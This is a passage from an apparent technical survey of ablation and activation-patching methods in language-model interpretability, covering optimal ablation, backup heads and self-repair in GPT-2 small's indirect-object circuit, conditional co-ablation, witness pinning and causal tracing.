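- a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal prediction on prompt x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. The search uses gradient descent and usually starts from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. The average loss from a randomly drawn replacement is the average over the constants it might draw, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best of them. The optimal constant contains no more information about the individual prompt than the replacements used in zero, mean or resample ablation, so any extra damage from those methods must come from spoofing.

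Li and Janson compared ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. So about nine tenths of the typical damage from zero ablation was not caused by lost information.

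The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they considered the best earlier method when a well-matched prompt is available. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

By definition, optimal ablation measures how much the model depends on what a component writes about each individual prompt, so it can miss information that all the task's prompts share. If a head wrote exactly the same "a name was repeated" signal on every IOI sentence, the best constant would be that signal, and the head's measured importance would be zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. Replacing the head's output with its average over the three-name sentences removes this shared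 information but causes more spoofing.

Later work has made limited use of optimal ablation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used it to search for circuits in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They scored how far the resulting circuits departed from the full model across many circuit sizes, where 0 is best. For GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation scored 0.30, mean ablation 0.29, counterfactual ablation 0.03 and random circuits 0.75.

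This isn't quite a fair test, because the benchmark evaluates circuits with counterfactual ablation, which favors circuits found that way. Mueller and colleagues also lacked the computing power to learn the constants together with the circuit, as Li and Janson do, so they learned them separately. The result is weak evidence of how well optimal ablation measures one component's importance. It does show that the method takes a lot of computation, since it became too slow for the larger models.

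### Real values in the wrong place

Spoofing is hard to avoid because combining parts of normal activations can produce an abnormal one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disk of radius r centered at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) combines two points on the disk's edge into (r, r), which is outside the disk, about 1.41r from its center. The same can happen with almost any shape.

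The effect of the abnormal part of an activation depends on the later layers. It is harmless if it doesn't affect their output. But it can turn on pathways that are normally inactive, and these may even produce the behavior the researcher expected for the wrong reason.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested two ways of corrupting prompts in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They either replaced the second occurrence of the repeated name with the other name or added strong random noise to its embedding, and then restored one attention head at a time. Head 0.10 appeared to hurt the model's performance under noise, but not when the names were swapped. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by attending from the second occurrence of the name to the first. This attention pattern largely disappeared under noise,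 which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism under study.

Damage from wrong content can also be informative. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, ablate each part of a model twice, once with zeros and once with its activation from a similar prompt. They measure each effect as

- ST = average of (Y − Y′)² / (2 × variance of Y)

where Y is the normal logit difference and Y′ is the logit difference after the change. Subtracting the effect of zeroing from the effect of swapping gives a score for each part. A positive score means that wrong content does more harm than no content, so the part probably carries information specific to the prompt. A negative score means that the model mainly needs the part to be running. In the ideal case ST lies between 0 and 1, so Guo and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a warning of abnormal activations and don't interpret that part.

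GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the output of the first MLP layer at the last token with its output on the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th in the model's predictions. Across 500 factual prompts, swapping this layer's output had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it. Zero ablation ranked the layer ninth of 24 parts, while Guo and colleagues' own score ranked it first.

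Li and Janson treat this extra damage as contamination, while Guo and colleagues treat it as evidence, because they are asking different questions. A large effect from wrong content shows that later layers use what the part writes, but not how much worse the model would do without that part.

### Needed for this task, or needed for everything

Ablation can also give a false positive when the model needs a component for almost everything it does. Removing the component breaks the task but doesn't show how the model performs that task in particular. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small is a likely example. It was the only MLP layer whose removal by itself broke IOI, and Zhang and Nanda note that it strongly influences the model's output whatever the task.

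The simplest control is to remove a random set of parts of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five language models. For each task they selected the attention heads and MLP layers that an automatic method ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half the examples. They then zeroed this set and compared the result with zeroing an equally large random set, drawn from the remaining components and with the same mix of heads and MLP layers:

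- necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the selected set) / normal accuracy

For five of the six tasks, the selected components clearly mattered more than the random ones. But this control can't show whether a component serves one task or all of them, since either kind matters more than a random component.

Li and Subramani therefore also removed the components selected for other tasks. On average, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components did. With a second selection method, the difference was 5.4 points. The tasks' component sets overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. The conclusions also held with mean ablation, so the use of zero ablation doesn't explain them.

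Removing even the components that appeared in only one task's set usually hurt other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components cut accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

Smaller parts were more task-specific. When Li and Subramani selected individual MLP neurons, removing a task's own neurons did 29.4 or 26.8 points more damage than removing another task's, depending on the selection method. But the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of those selected for a typical example, and removing the neurons selected for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

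Researchers can also check specificity within a task. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes internal features of GPT-2 small that respond to particular names in IOI. Removing one of them lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 when its name was the answer and had essentially no effect on other prompts. Averaged over all prompts, removing the top feature lowered the logit difference by only 0.11, so the overall average hid most of a specific effect.

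*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports attention heads that support the right answer in one task and oppose it in another. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks would get these heads' general role wrong.

The strongest of these controls is a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from studies of brain damage. If removing part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, task 1 may simply be easier to disrupt. Finding a part B whose removal impairs task 2 but not task 1 rules out that explanation. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in example prompts by swapping activations at the last token. Swapping the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer ruined factual recall but left the IOI answer largely intact, while swapping the output of the attention heads in layer 9 did the opposite.

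Some controls check whether a side effect of the removal caused the damage. Deleting part of a weight matrix also reduces the matrix's magnitude, which could do damage by itself. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) tests this on math word problems. Deleting part of the spectrum of a Llama model's weights cut accuracy from 57.8 to 32.7 percent. Scaling up the remainder to restore the original magnitude left accuracy at 31.9 percent, so the reduced magnitude was not the cause.

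### Editing the weights and patching one run

The Llama experiment changed the model's weights, which affected every later run on every prompt, whereas activation patching changes a single run. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out when the two methods should agree.

In Khemais's simplified model, each component adds an amount α(x) on prompt x, and a fixed factor β converts this amount into a contribution to the final score. The sign of the score decides the answer. The effects on the score are:

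- ablation: −β α(x)
- patching from prompt x′: β (α(x′) − α(x))

The effect of ablating a component on the score depends on the component's full output on the prompt, while the effect of patching it depends on how that output differs between the two prompts. Either effect can be large when the other is small. For example, if a head writes the same vector on every prompt, ablating it can change the score but patching it cannot.

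Khemais also constructs the opposite case. Two components each contribute 1 on prompt x′ and −0.5 on prompt x, and nothing else contributes, so the score is 2 on x′ and −1 on x. Patching either component's value from x′ into the run on x raises the score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating either component raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Each component is therefore sufficient to flip the answer, but neither is necessary for the original one. The two experiments disagree only because ablation replaces a component's contribution with zero, while patching replaces it with its value on x′. The effects add, so there is no interaction of the kind that makes noising and denoising differ.

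The same reasoning covers the other kinds of ablation. In this model, replacing a component's amount with any value a changes the score by β (a − α(x)). Zero ablation sets a to 0, mean ablation sets it to an average and patching sets it to the value from another prompt. What matters is the replacement value, and not whether the researcher edits weights or activations. Khemais proves that, for a single component, removing the same directions from its weights or from its activations gives identical results throughout the network. In five small trained transformers, the measured gap was never more than 0.000008 logits. (Projecting out a direction has problems of its own: *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that removing a probe's direction does not remove what the probe read.)

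Khemais found that patching and ablation gave conflicting results in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. A marker in each prompt showed whether the key appeared directly or in a fixed code that the network had to decode. Patching the first MLP layer's output between the two formats changed the answer 85 percent of the time. With the corresponding directions removed from the weights, the network still answered 57 percent of the coded questions correctly. In nearly all of its errors, it treated the coded key as the actual key, so the removal had damaged the decoding step but not the lookup.

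Removing several components at once is less predictable. In another of these networks, removing part of one attention head's output made the network wrongly decode 93 percent of the plain keys, though it still handled 96 percent of the coded keys. When Khemais also removed part of the same layer's MLP output, the network answered 99.7 percent of the plain questions correctly but misread 97.7 percent of the coded keys. The network therefore needed the head for plain keys only when the MLP layer was intact.

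*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds this concern into its method, which splits weight matrices into subcomponents. A subcomponent counts as unimportant for a prompt only if removing it, fully or partly, in any combination with other unimportant ones, leaves the model's output nearly unchanged. There are too many combinations to check, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that do the most damage. Optimal ablation does the opposite of this search, looking for the least harmful way to remove a part.

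### The claim that a clean result supports

An ablation report also has to state which token positions were ablated. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a small protein model that almost always predicts methionine as a protein's first amino acid. They hid the first amino acid and zeroed each layer's attention and MLP output at that position. Removing the last layer's attention output broke the prediction in 91 percent of sequences, and no other output was widely needed. When they zeroed the same outputs at every position, several early MLP layers were also necessary. Those layers prepare information at a special token that comes before the protein, and the first experiment had left that token untouched.

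In full, "head 9.9 is necessary for IOI" describes the result of an experiment on GPT-2 small, using IOI sentences from these 15 templates. The experiment replaces the head's output at the last token with its average over three-name sentences from the same template, then lets all later layers recompute. This lowers the model's average logit difference by a measured amount. The result supports the claim that the model's preference for the right name depends, to that degree, on information that the head's output carries and the average lacks.

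Each stronger claim needs another experiment. To say that the head matters more than most, a researcher has to compare the effect of ablating it with that of ablating random heads. To say that it serves IOI in particular, they have to show that the same ablation does much less harm to other tasks. To say that lost information caused the drop, they have to show that the drop persists when the head's output is replaced with something less disruptive. A drop of zero doesn't show that the head is unimportant, because later components may have made up for its absence.

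## Backups and interactions that hide a needed part

Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once to check whether they had overlooked any other heads that copy the right name to the output in the IOI task. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that had taken over. This form of noising changes a head's output only on its direct route to the logits, so the change does not affect other attention heads. Several heads that had contributed little before the ablation now contributed most. Wang and colleagues selected the eight whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2 percent and that did not already belong to another group. They named these the Backup Name Mover Heads and described the choice of eight as arbitrary.

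Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Because of it, a necessity test can miss both the main heads and their backups.

### How GPT-2 small makes up the loss

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each head's output directly raises the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's. They did this before and after ablating the Name Mover Heads to see how the contributions shift between heads.

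| | Intact model | Name Mover Heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of the 3 Name Mover Heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Direct contribution of the 8 Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Direct contribution of the other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.17, so about half of the compensation came from heads outside the group that Wang and colleagues named. Some of it probably came from the two Negative Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues found that these heads contributed less against the right name after the ablation, and that one of them, head 10.7, began to contribute in its favor.

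Ablating the two groups together shows how much they hide each other:

| Heads ablated | Sum of the drops from ablating each head alone | Drop from ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Mover Heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone has little effect, but removing both cuts the model's logit difference in half. Half of the difference remains without these eleven heads, so other heads can also move the name.

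The drop of 0.28 is 11 percent of the intact model's logit difference of 2.57. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a drop of 5 percent from an intact score of 3.56. Gong and colleagues do not explain these gaps, but their method differs in two ways. They used a single sentence template, in which the right name always comes first, while Wang and colleagues used 15 templates with the names in either order. Gong and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, while Wang and colleagues replaced them with averages over three-name sentences. Either difference could account for the larger drop, but the intact model's lower score must come from the prompts, because it was measured without ablation.

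### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, which favors networks that still work with parts missing. They did not know whether self-repair occurred beyond the one task they studied.

In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior on a larger scale. When they ablated whole attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts, later layers partly compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Their model had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain the effect.

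Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda followed in 2024 with ablations of single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and its strength varied a great deal between prompts. They identified two mechanisms that don't require any dedicated backup:

- Layer normalization rescales the residual stream to a standard size before later components read it. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including other support for the same answer.
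- Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of what earlier components write. When a head's output disappears, they have less to cancel and reduce the answer's score by less.

The Negative Name Mover Heads appear to work like these neurons. Research from 2024 described the role of one of them, head 10.7, as copy suppression, which means it lowers the score of a word that earlier heads are already copying from the text. When the Name Mover Heads are removed, there is less copying to suppress.

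Ablating a needed component can have only a small effect, either because a second component does the same job or because the ablation also weakens something that was suppressing the answer.

### Conditional co-ablation

If a researcher already knows the main heads, ablating them should expose the backups. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general search method called conditional co-ablation.

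They first show why an ordinary search can fail, using a small example. Let q be the main path's signal, which is 1 when the path is present and 0 when it is missing, and let b be the backup's signal. The output is

- output = q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the backup's value, b. Removing the backup or slightly changing its activation therefore has no effect, just as it would for a component with no role. When q is 0, the output equals b, so the behavior depends entirely on the backup. Gong and colleagues conclude that no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish a perfect backup from an irrelevant component.

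The search for backups in IOI has four steps:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the three Name Mover Heads together and record the output of this damaged model as a new baseline.
3. Ablate each candidate again, this time in addition to the Name Mover Heads, and measure the change from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 3, and rank the candidates by this growth.

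A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. A backup scores high because its effect grows. The growth reflects the candidate's interactions with each Name Mover Head, each pair of them and all three together, so there is no need to measure these separately.

Gong and colleagues measure a change in output by calculating the variance of the changes in every token's logit, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Raising all logits by the same amount therefore counts as no change, which is right because it doesn't change the probabilities. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Scoring all 141 candidates in GPT-2 small with 48 prompts takes less than six seconds on one graphics processor.

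### How well the search finds known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backup heads from 2022. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 for a random ranking).

| Ranking of heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of importance in the intact model | 0.665 |
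| Ablation effect after removing the Name Mover Heads | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. A head that has a large effect after the removal may have had an equally large effect before it, and subtracting the earlier effect from the later one excludes such heads.

Ranking heads by the difference between the two effects gave an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20. Ranking by the ratio did better, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept the difference partly because the ratio becomes unstable when a head's effect in the intact model is close to zero.

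The backups were also easier to detect than the figure of 0.665 suggests. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the Name Mover Heads, and reached 0.93 without ablating anything. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name gave 0.96, though this requires knowing what a Name Mover Head does. So the backups can be clearly detected in the intact model, though mostly not by measuring their effect there. Showing that a head takes over still requires an intervention.

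Gong and colleagues tested whether any serious damage would bring out the same backup heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the Name Mover Heads in depth, harm to the task and how far their removal shifted the output. Using these wrong sets as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than guessing, so finding the backups depends on removing the right heads.

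The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by removing the Name Mover Heads. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second reference set without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were among the original eight. Ranking heads by growth picked out these five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ranking by ablation effect in the intact model.

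In another experiment, Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response preserves the answer. They ablated the Name Mover Heads and held the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the top eight heads from the growth ranking in the same way lowered it by a further 0.90, and holding random heads lowered it by 0.27, though the random result varied widely.

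The backups take over gradually as the Name Mover Heads weaken. When Gong and colleagues reduced those heads' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average performance loss from also ablating one backup rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.10. The backups already contribute a little in the intact model.

### Beyond GPT-2 small

No other model has an agreed list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test on eight models from six families, ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how well it predicted the second copy, a task that relies on induction heads. They then ablated each model's four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by growth, and compared the damage with that caused by ablating the same four plus ten random heads.

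Removing the heads chosen by growth did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much. It also did more damage than removing the model's next ten induction heads in five of the eight. But removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model did slightly more damage on average, at 6.86 times the random damage compared with 6.70.

This is fairly weak evidence that the method finds backups elsewhere, because removing any ten important heads would add to the damage, whether or not their importance grew after the first removal. A more direct test, on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, compared how much each head's importance grew with its share of the repair. The two were positively related in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

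Conditional co-ablation also requires a researcher to supply the main heads, so it cannot start if ordinary ablation failed to identify them because of their backups.

### Heads whose two effects disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared noising and denoising for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a three-name sentence. The difference between the two results is the interaction effect (INT), the part of a head's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

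| Head | Group | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. Head 9.6 ranks second by restoring but 142nd of 144 by noising. Noising it *raises* the logit difference, which places it among the heads that seem to harm the task. A researcher who ranked heads by noising alone would probably discard head 9.6, although it is one of the three heads that write the answer.

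Denoising, in turn, misses head 8.6, which ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising. This head helps the Name Mover Heads avoid the repeated name. In a corrupted run about Alice, Bob and Charlie, "Mary" isn't in the sentence, so steering attention away from "John" can't lead to the right answer. The induction heads have nearly the same profile because they help supply the signal that head 8.6 passes on.

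### Backups that do not back anything up

A negative INT, like that of the Name Mover Heads, suggests that a head is partly redundant but doesn't identify what it is redundant with. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how noising a second head or group changes the effect of noising the first. They call this change the cross-interaction. It is positive if the first head matters more once the second is removed, as in the OR circuit, where removing B raises the effect of removing A from 0 to 1. It is negative if the first head matters less, as in the AND circuit, where A has no effect once B is removed.

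They applied this test to the eight supposed backups:

| Head | Behavior that Wang and colleagues observed | Noising effect with Name Mover Heads intact | Change after noising the Name Mover Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | like a Name Mover Head | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | like a Name Mover Head | 0.11 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | like a Name Mover Head | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.6 | like a Name Mover Head | 0.18 | +0.10 |
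| 9.7 | attends to the second "John" | 0.34 | +0.03 |
| 11.9 | attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| 10.2 | attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.05 | +0.26 |
| 11.2 | favors the wrong name | −0.36 | +0.60 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble Name Mover Heads have about the same effect whether or not the Name Mover Heads are working. When the Name Mover Heads stop working, the largest changes are in heads that resemble them less, and head 11.2 even goes from hurting the task to helping it.

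How Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads may explain part of this. They required a head to have a large enough direct effect after the ablation but did not require that effect to have grown by any set amount, so a head with a small, steady contribution could qualify. The two experiments also differ in what they insert and in whether they let other heads react, so a head could count as a backup in one and not in the other.

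Head 10.7 changes more than any other head in this table. Its noising effect rises from −1.25 to 0.27 when the Name Mover Heads are removed, a change of 1.52. This fits the copy-suppression explanation and supports the idea that self-repair in IOI depends heavily on a head that stops opposing the answer.

The same measurement can distinguish backups from heads that work in sequence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-Inhibition Heads with each of the nine earlier heads that feed them information about the repeated name. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, meaning that each head matters less when the other is missing, as expected of heads that work in sequence.

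MLP layers can back each other up too. When GPT-2 small had to complete a span of years with a later year, ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the two separate drops combined. The original study of this task described the early MLP layers mostly as a chain and did not ablate them in combination.

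### When removing more costs less

Interactions can also make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Noising all 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the gap between the averages isn't due to a few outliers.

The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, and noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. But when the circuit is noised, they push the model toward the wrong name, and noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

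If the intact model scores close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, noising every head leaves it roughly undecided between "Mary" and "John", while noising only the circuit makes it prefer "John". The drop of 4.75 therefore includes both the loss of the circuit's own contribution and the effect of running the other heads without the circuit.

### Holding the backup still

Conditional co-ablation finds a backup by removing the main component. Witness pinning instead stops the backup from reacting, so that the main component's effect becomes visible. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, take the idea from philosophical work on causation and explain it with the example of the two rock throwers.

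In the version where Suzy's rock gets there first, her throw fails the simple counterfactual test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without hers. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy did not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause under this modified test.

A fact held fixed in this way is a witness. In a network, the witnesses are components downstream of the one under study, and the experimenter pins them to the activations they had in the original run. For a component M and witnesses W, the noising effect becomes

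- NIE with witnesses = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a))

The first term is the ordinary clean output. In the second, M has its corrupted activation but the witnesses keep their clean ones, so they can't compensate for the corruption. Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average the effect over many random choices of witnesses.

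In GPT-2 small, pinning reverses the ranking of the two groups. Without pinning, the noising effect was 0.14 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.74 for the backups. With pinning, it rose to 1.16 for the Name Mover Heads and fell to 0.60 for the backups. These figures aren't comparable with the June results for individual heads, because the corrupted prompts here replaced only the second "John".

The benefit of pinning did not carry over well to searching for whole circuits. They built JuntaLearner, a search method that scores sets of heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. They tested it with and without pinning on five tasks in three models, and scored the circuits on how well they work alone, how much damage removing them does, and how far that damage is limited to the intended task.

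Pinning all eligible witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the damage more specific to the task but lowered the other two scores. Most of these differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, and the two drops on Qwen3-1.7B were the clearest. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues chose default settings without pinning for all three models.

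One likely reason is that pinning blocks the model's normal routes as well as its backups. An S-Inhibition Head affects the answer mainly by changing where the Name Mover Heads look. If the experimenter pins the Name Mover Heads to their clean outputs, noising the S-Inhibition Head can no longer affect the answer through them, so a necessary head looks unnecessary. Random pinning will sometimes stop a backup from compensating, but it will also sometimes block a normal route like this one.

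Scoring heads in sets also exposes backups without pinning anything. When a set contains both a main head and its backup, noising the set removes both. Starting with larger sets gave better results than training on one head at a time, on all three scores and all three models.

### Is a part with a backup necessary?

There are two defensible answers, and they depend on whether the backup may react.

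If the rest of the network is allowed to compensate for their removal, the Name Mover Heads are not necessary for IOI. A part is necessary, in the ordinary sense, if the behavior fails without it, and GPT-2 small still ranks the correct name above the other one without these heads. This sense of "necessary" is the relevant one for predicting what a removal will do. An engineer who deletes a component to remove an unwanted behavior needs to know whether the behavior will survive, however much the component contributed before.

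On this view, the model needs at least one of the two groups, the Name Mover Heads or their backups, to keep its full preference for the right name, but neither group is necessary on its own. A description of the mechanism should therefore include both, which is why Wang and colleagues added a completeness criterion for circuits.

Holding the backup heads at their original activity changes the answer, because the question is then how the model produced this particular output. In the intact model, the Name Mover Heads contribute 2.52 to the logit difference and the backups contribute 0.57. Other heads would have contributed more if the Name Mover Heads had been missing, but that doesn't make the Name Mover Heads less responsible for this output, just as Suzy's throw is responsible for breaking the bottle even though Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise.

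One objection to this answer is that it relies on a state that never occurs in normal use, in which the Name Mover Heads are ablated but their backups keep the values they had before the ablation. This is a real drawback because such states can produce misleading results, but ordinary ablation also creates artificial states. With pinning, at least, the experimenter can't choose whatever value would make a component look important, because each witness has to keep the value it actually had.

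This constraint also means that pinning can't show that every redundant part matters. In the OR circuit, A and B are both active on the clean prompt. If B is pinned to its actual value of 1 and A is removed, the output is still 1, so A looks unnecessary whether or not B is pinned. Similarly, if Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, the bottle still breaks when Suzy's throw is removed and Billy's rock is held to what it actually did. In both cases, only removing the two together shows that the outcome depended on them.

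Gong and colleagues found that ablating the Name Mover Heads lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28 when all other heads can change their outputs in response. The drop is 0.85 when the eight known backup heads are held at their original outputs. Anyone claiming that the Name Mover Heads are or are not necessary needs to specify which experiment they mean.

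## Restoration experiments: what activation patching shows

Denoising, the form of activation patching that tests sufficiency, starts from a run in which the behavior is missing, whereas ablation starts from one in which the model behaves as usual.

### One experiment from start to finish

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". Ideally both names have the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up. The researcher:

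1. runs the clean prompt, saves the residual stream at the last token of "Colosseum" after some middle layer, and records the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" (say 4)
2. runs the corrupted prompt and records the same difference (say −4)
3. runs the corrupted prompt again, overwrites the residual stream at the last token of "Louvre" with the saved vector, lets the later layers compute as usual, and records the difference (say 3)
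4. calculates the share of the difference that came back:

- recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.875

Restoring one vector was enough to recover most of the preference for "Rome", but the result also depended on other parts of the prompt and network. The words "is in" still signaled that a place comes next, and the later layers still had to move the information to the end of the sentence and turn it into a word. The experiment doesn't test these parts, because they work the same way in both runs.

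The result also doesn't show what the vector contains. The earlier layers may already have looked up the city, so that the vector holds "Rome", or the vector may hold only "Colosseum" and the later layers look up the city. Restoring the landmark's word embeddings would recover 100 percent, because it turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, but that wouldn't show that the embeddings contain the city.

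Restoration therefore always works at the landmark before the first layer and at the last token after the final layer. The useful result is where it starts or stops working between those two points. If restoring the landmark's position works up to layer 20 and fails from layer 21 on, the necessary information from that position has already passed to other positions by then.

### Causal tracing

The best-known experiment of this kind is causal tracing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They corrupted each prompt by adding strong random noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "The Space Needle", and measured the probability of the right answer.

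The noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Strong effects were expected at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but not at this earlier token. When Meng and colleagues instead restored the outputs of MLP or attention layers at the subject's last token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6.

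They also repeated the restoration with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it in higher layers still worked. Freezing the attention layers did not have this effect. This experiment adds a necessity test to a sufficiency test. It shows that the early restorations worked only through the middle MLP layers, which makes it better evidence for the role of those layers than restoration alone.

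Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers store facts and retrieve them at the subject's last token. To test this, they built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which makes a small change to one MLP layer's output weights so that the activation for "Space Needle" retrieves a vector that leads the model to answer "Paris". Edits at the subject's last token carried over best to reworded prompts when made around layer 18, close to the layers tracing had identified. They took this as confirmation of their conclusion.

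### Locating a fact does not show where to edit it

The comparison between tracing and editing used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made it fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers. For many facts, tracing pointed outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. The edits worked anyway. They scored each one by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

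- rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If editing works best where the model stores the fact, a strong tracing effect at a layer should predict a high editing score there. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

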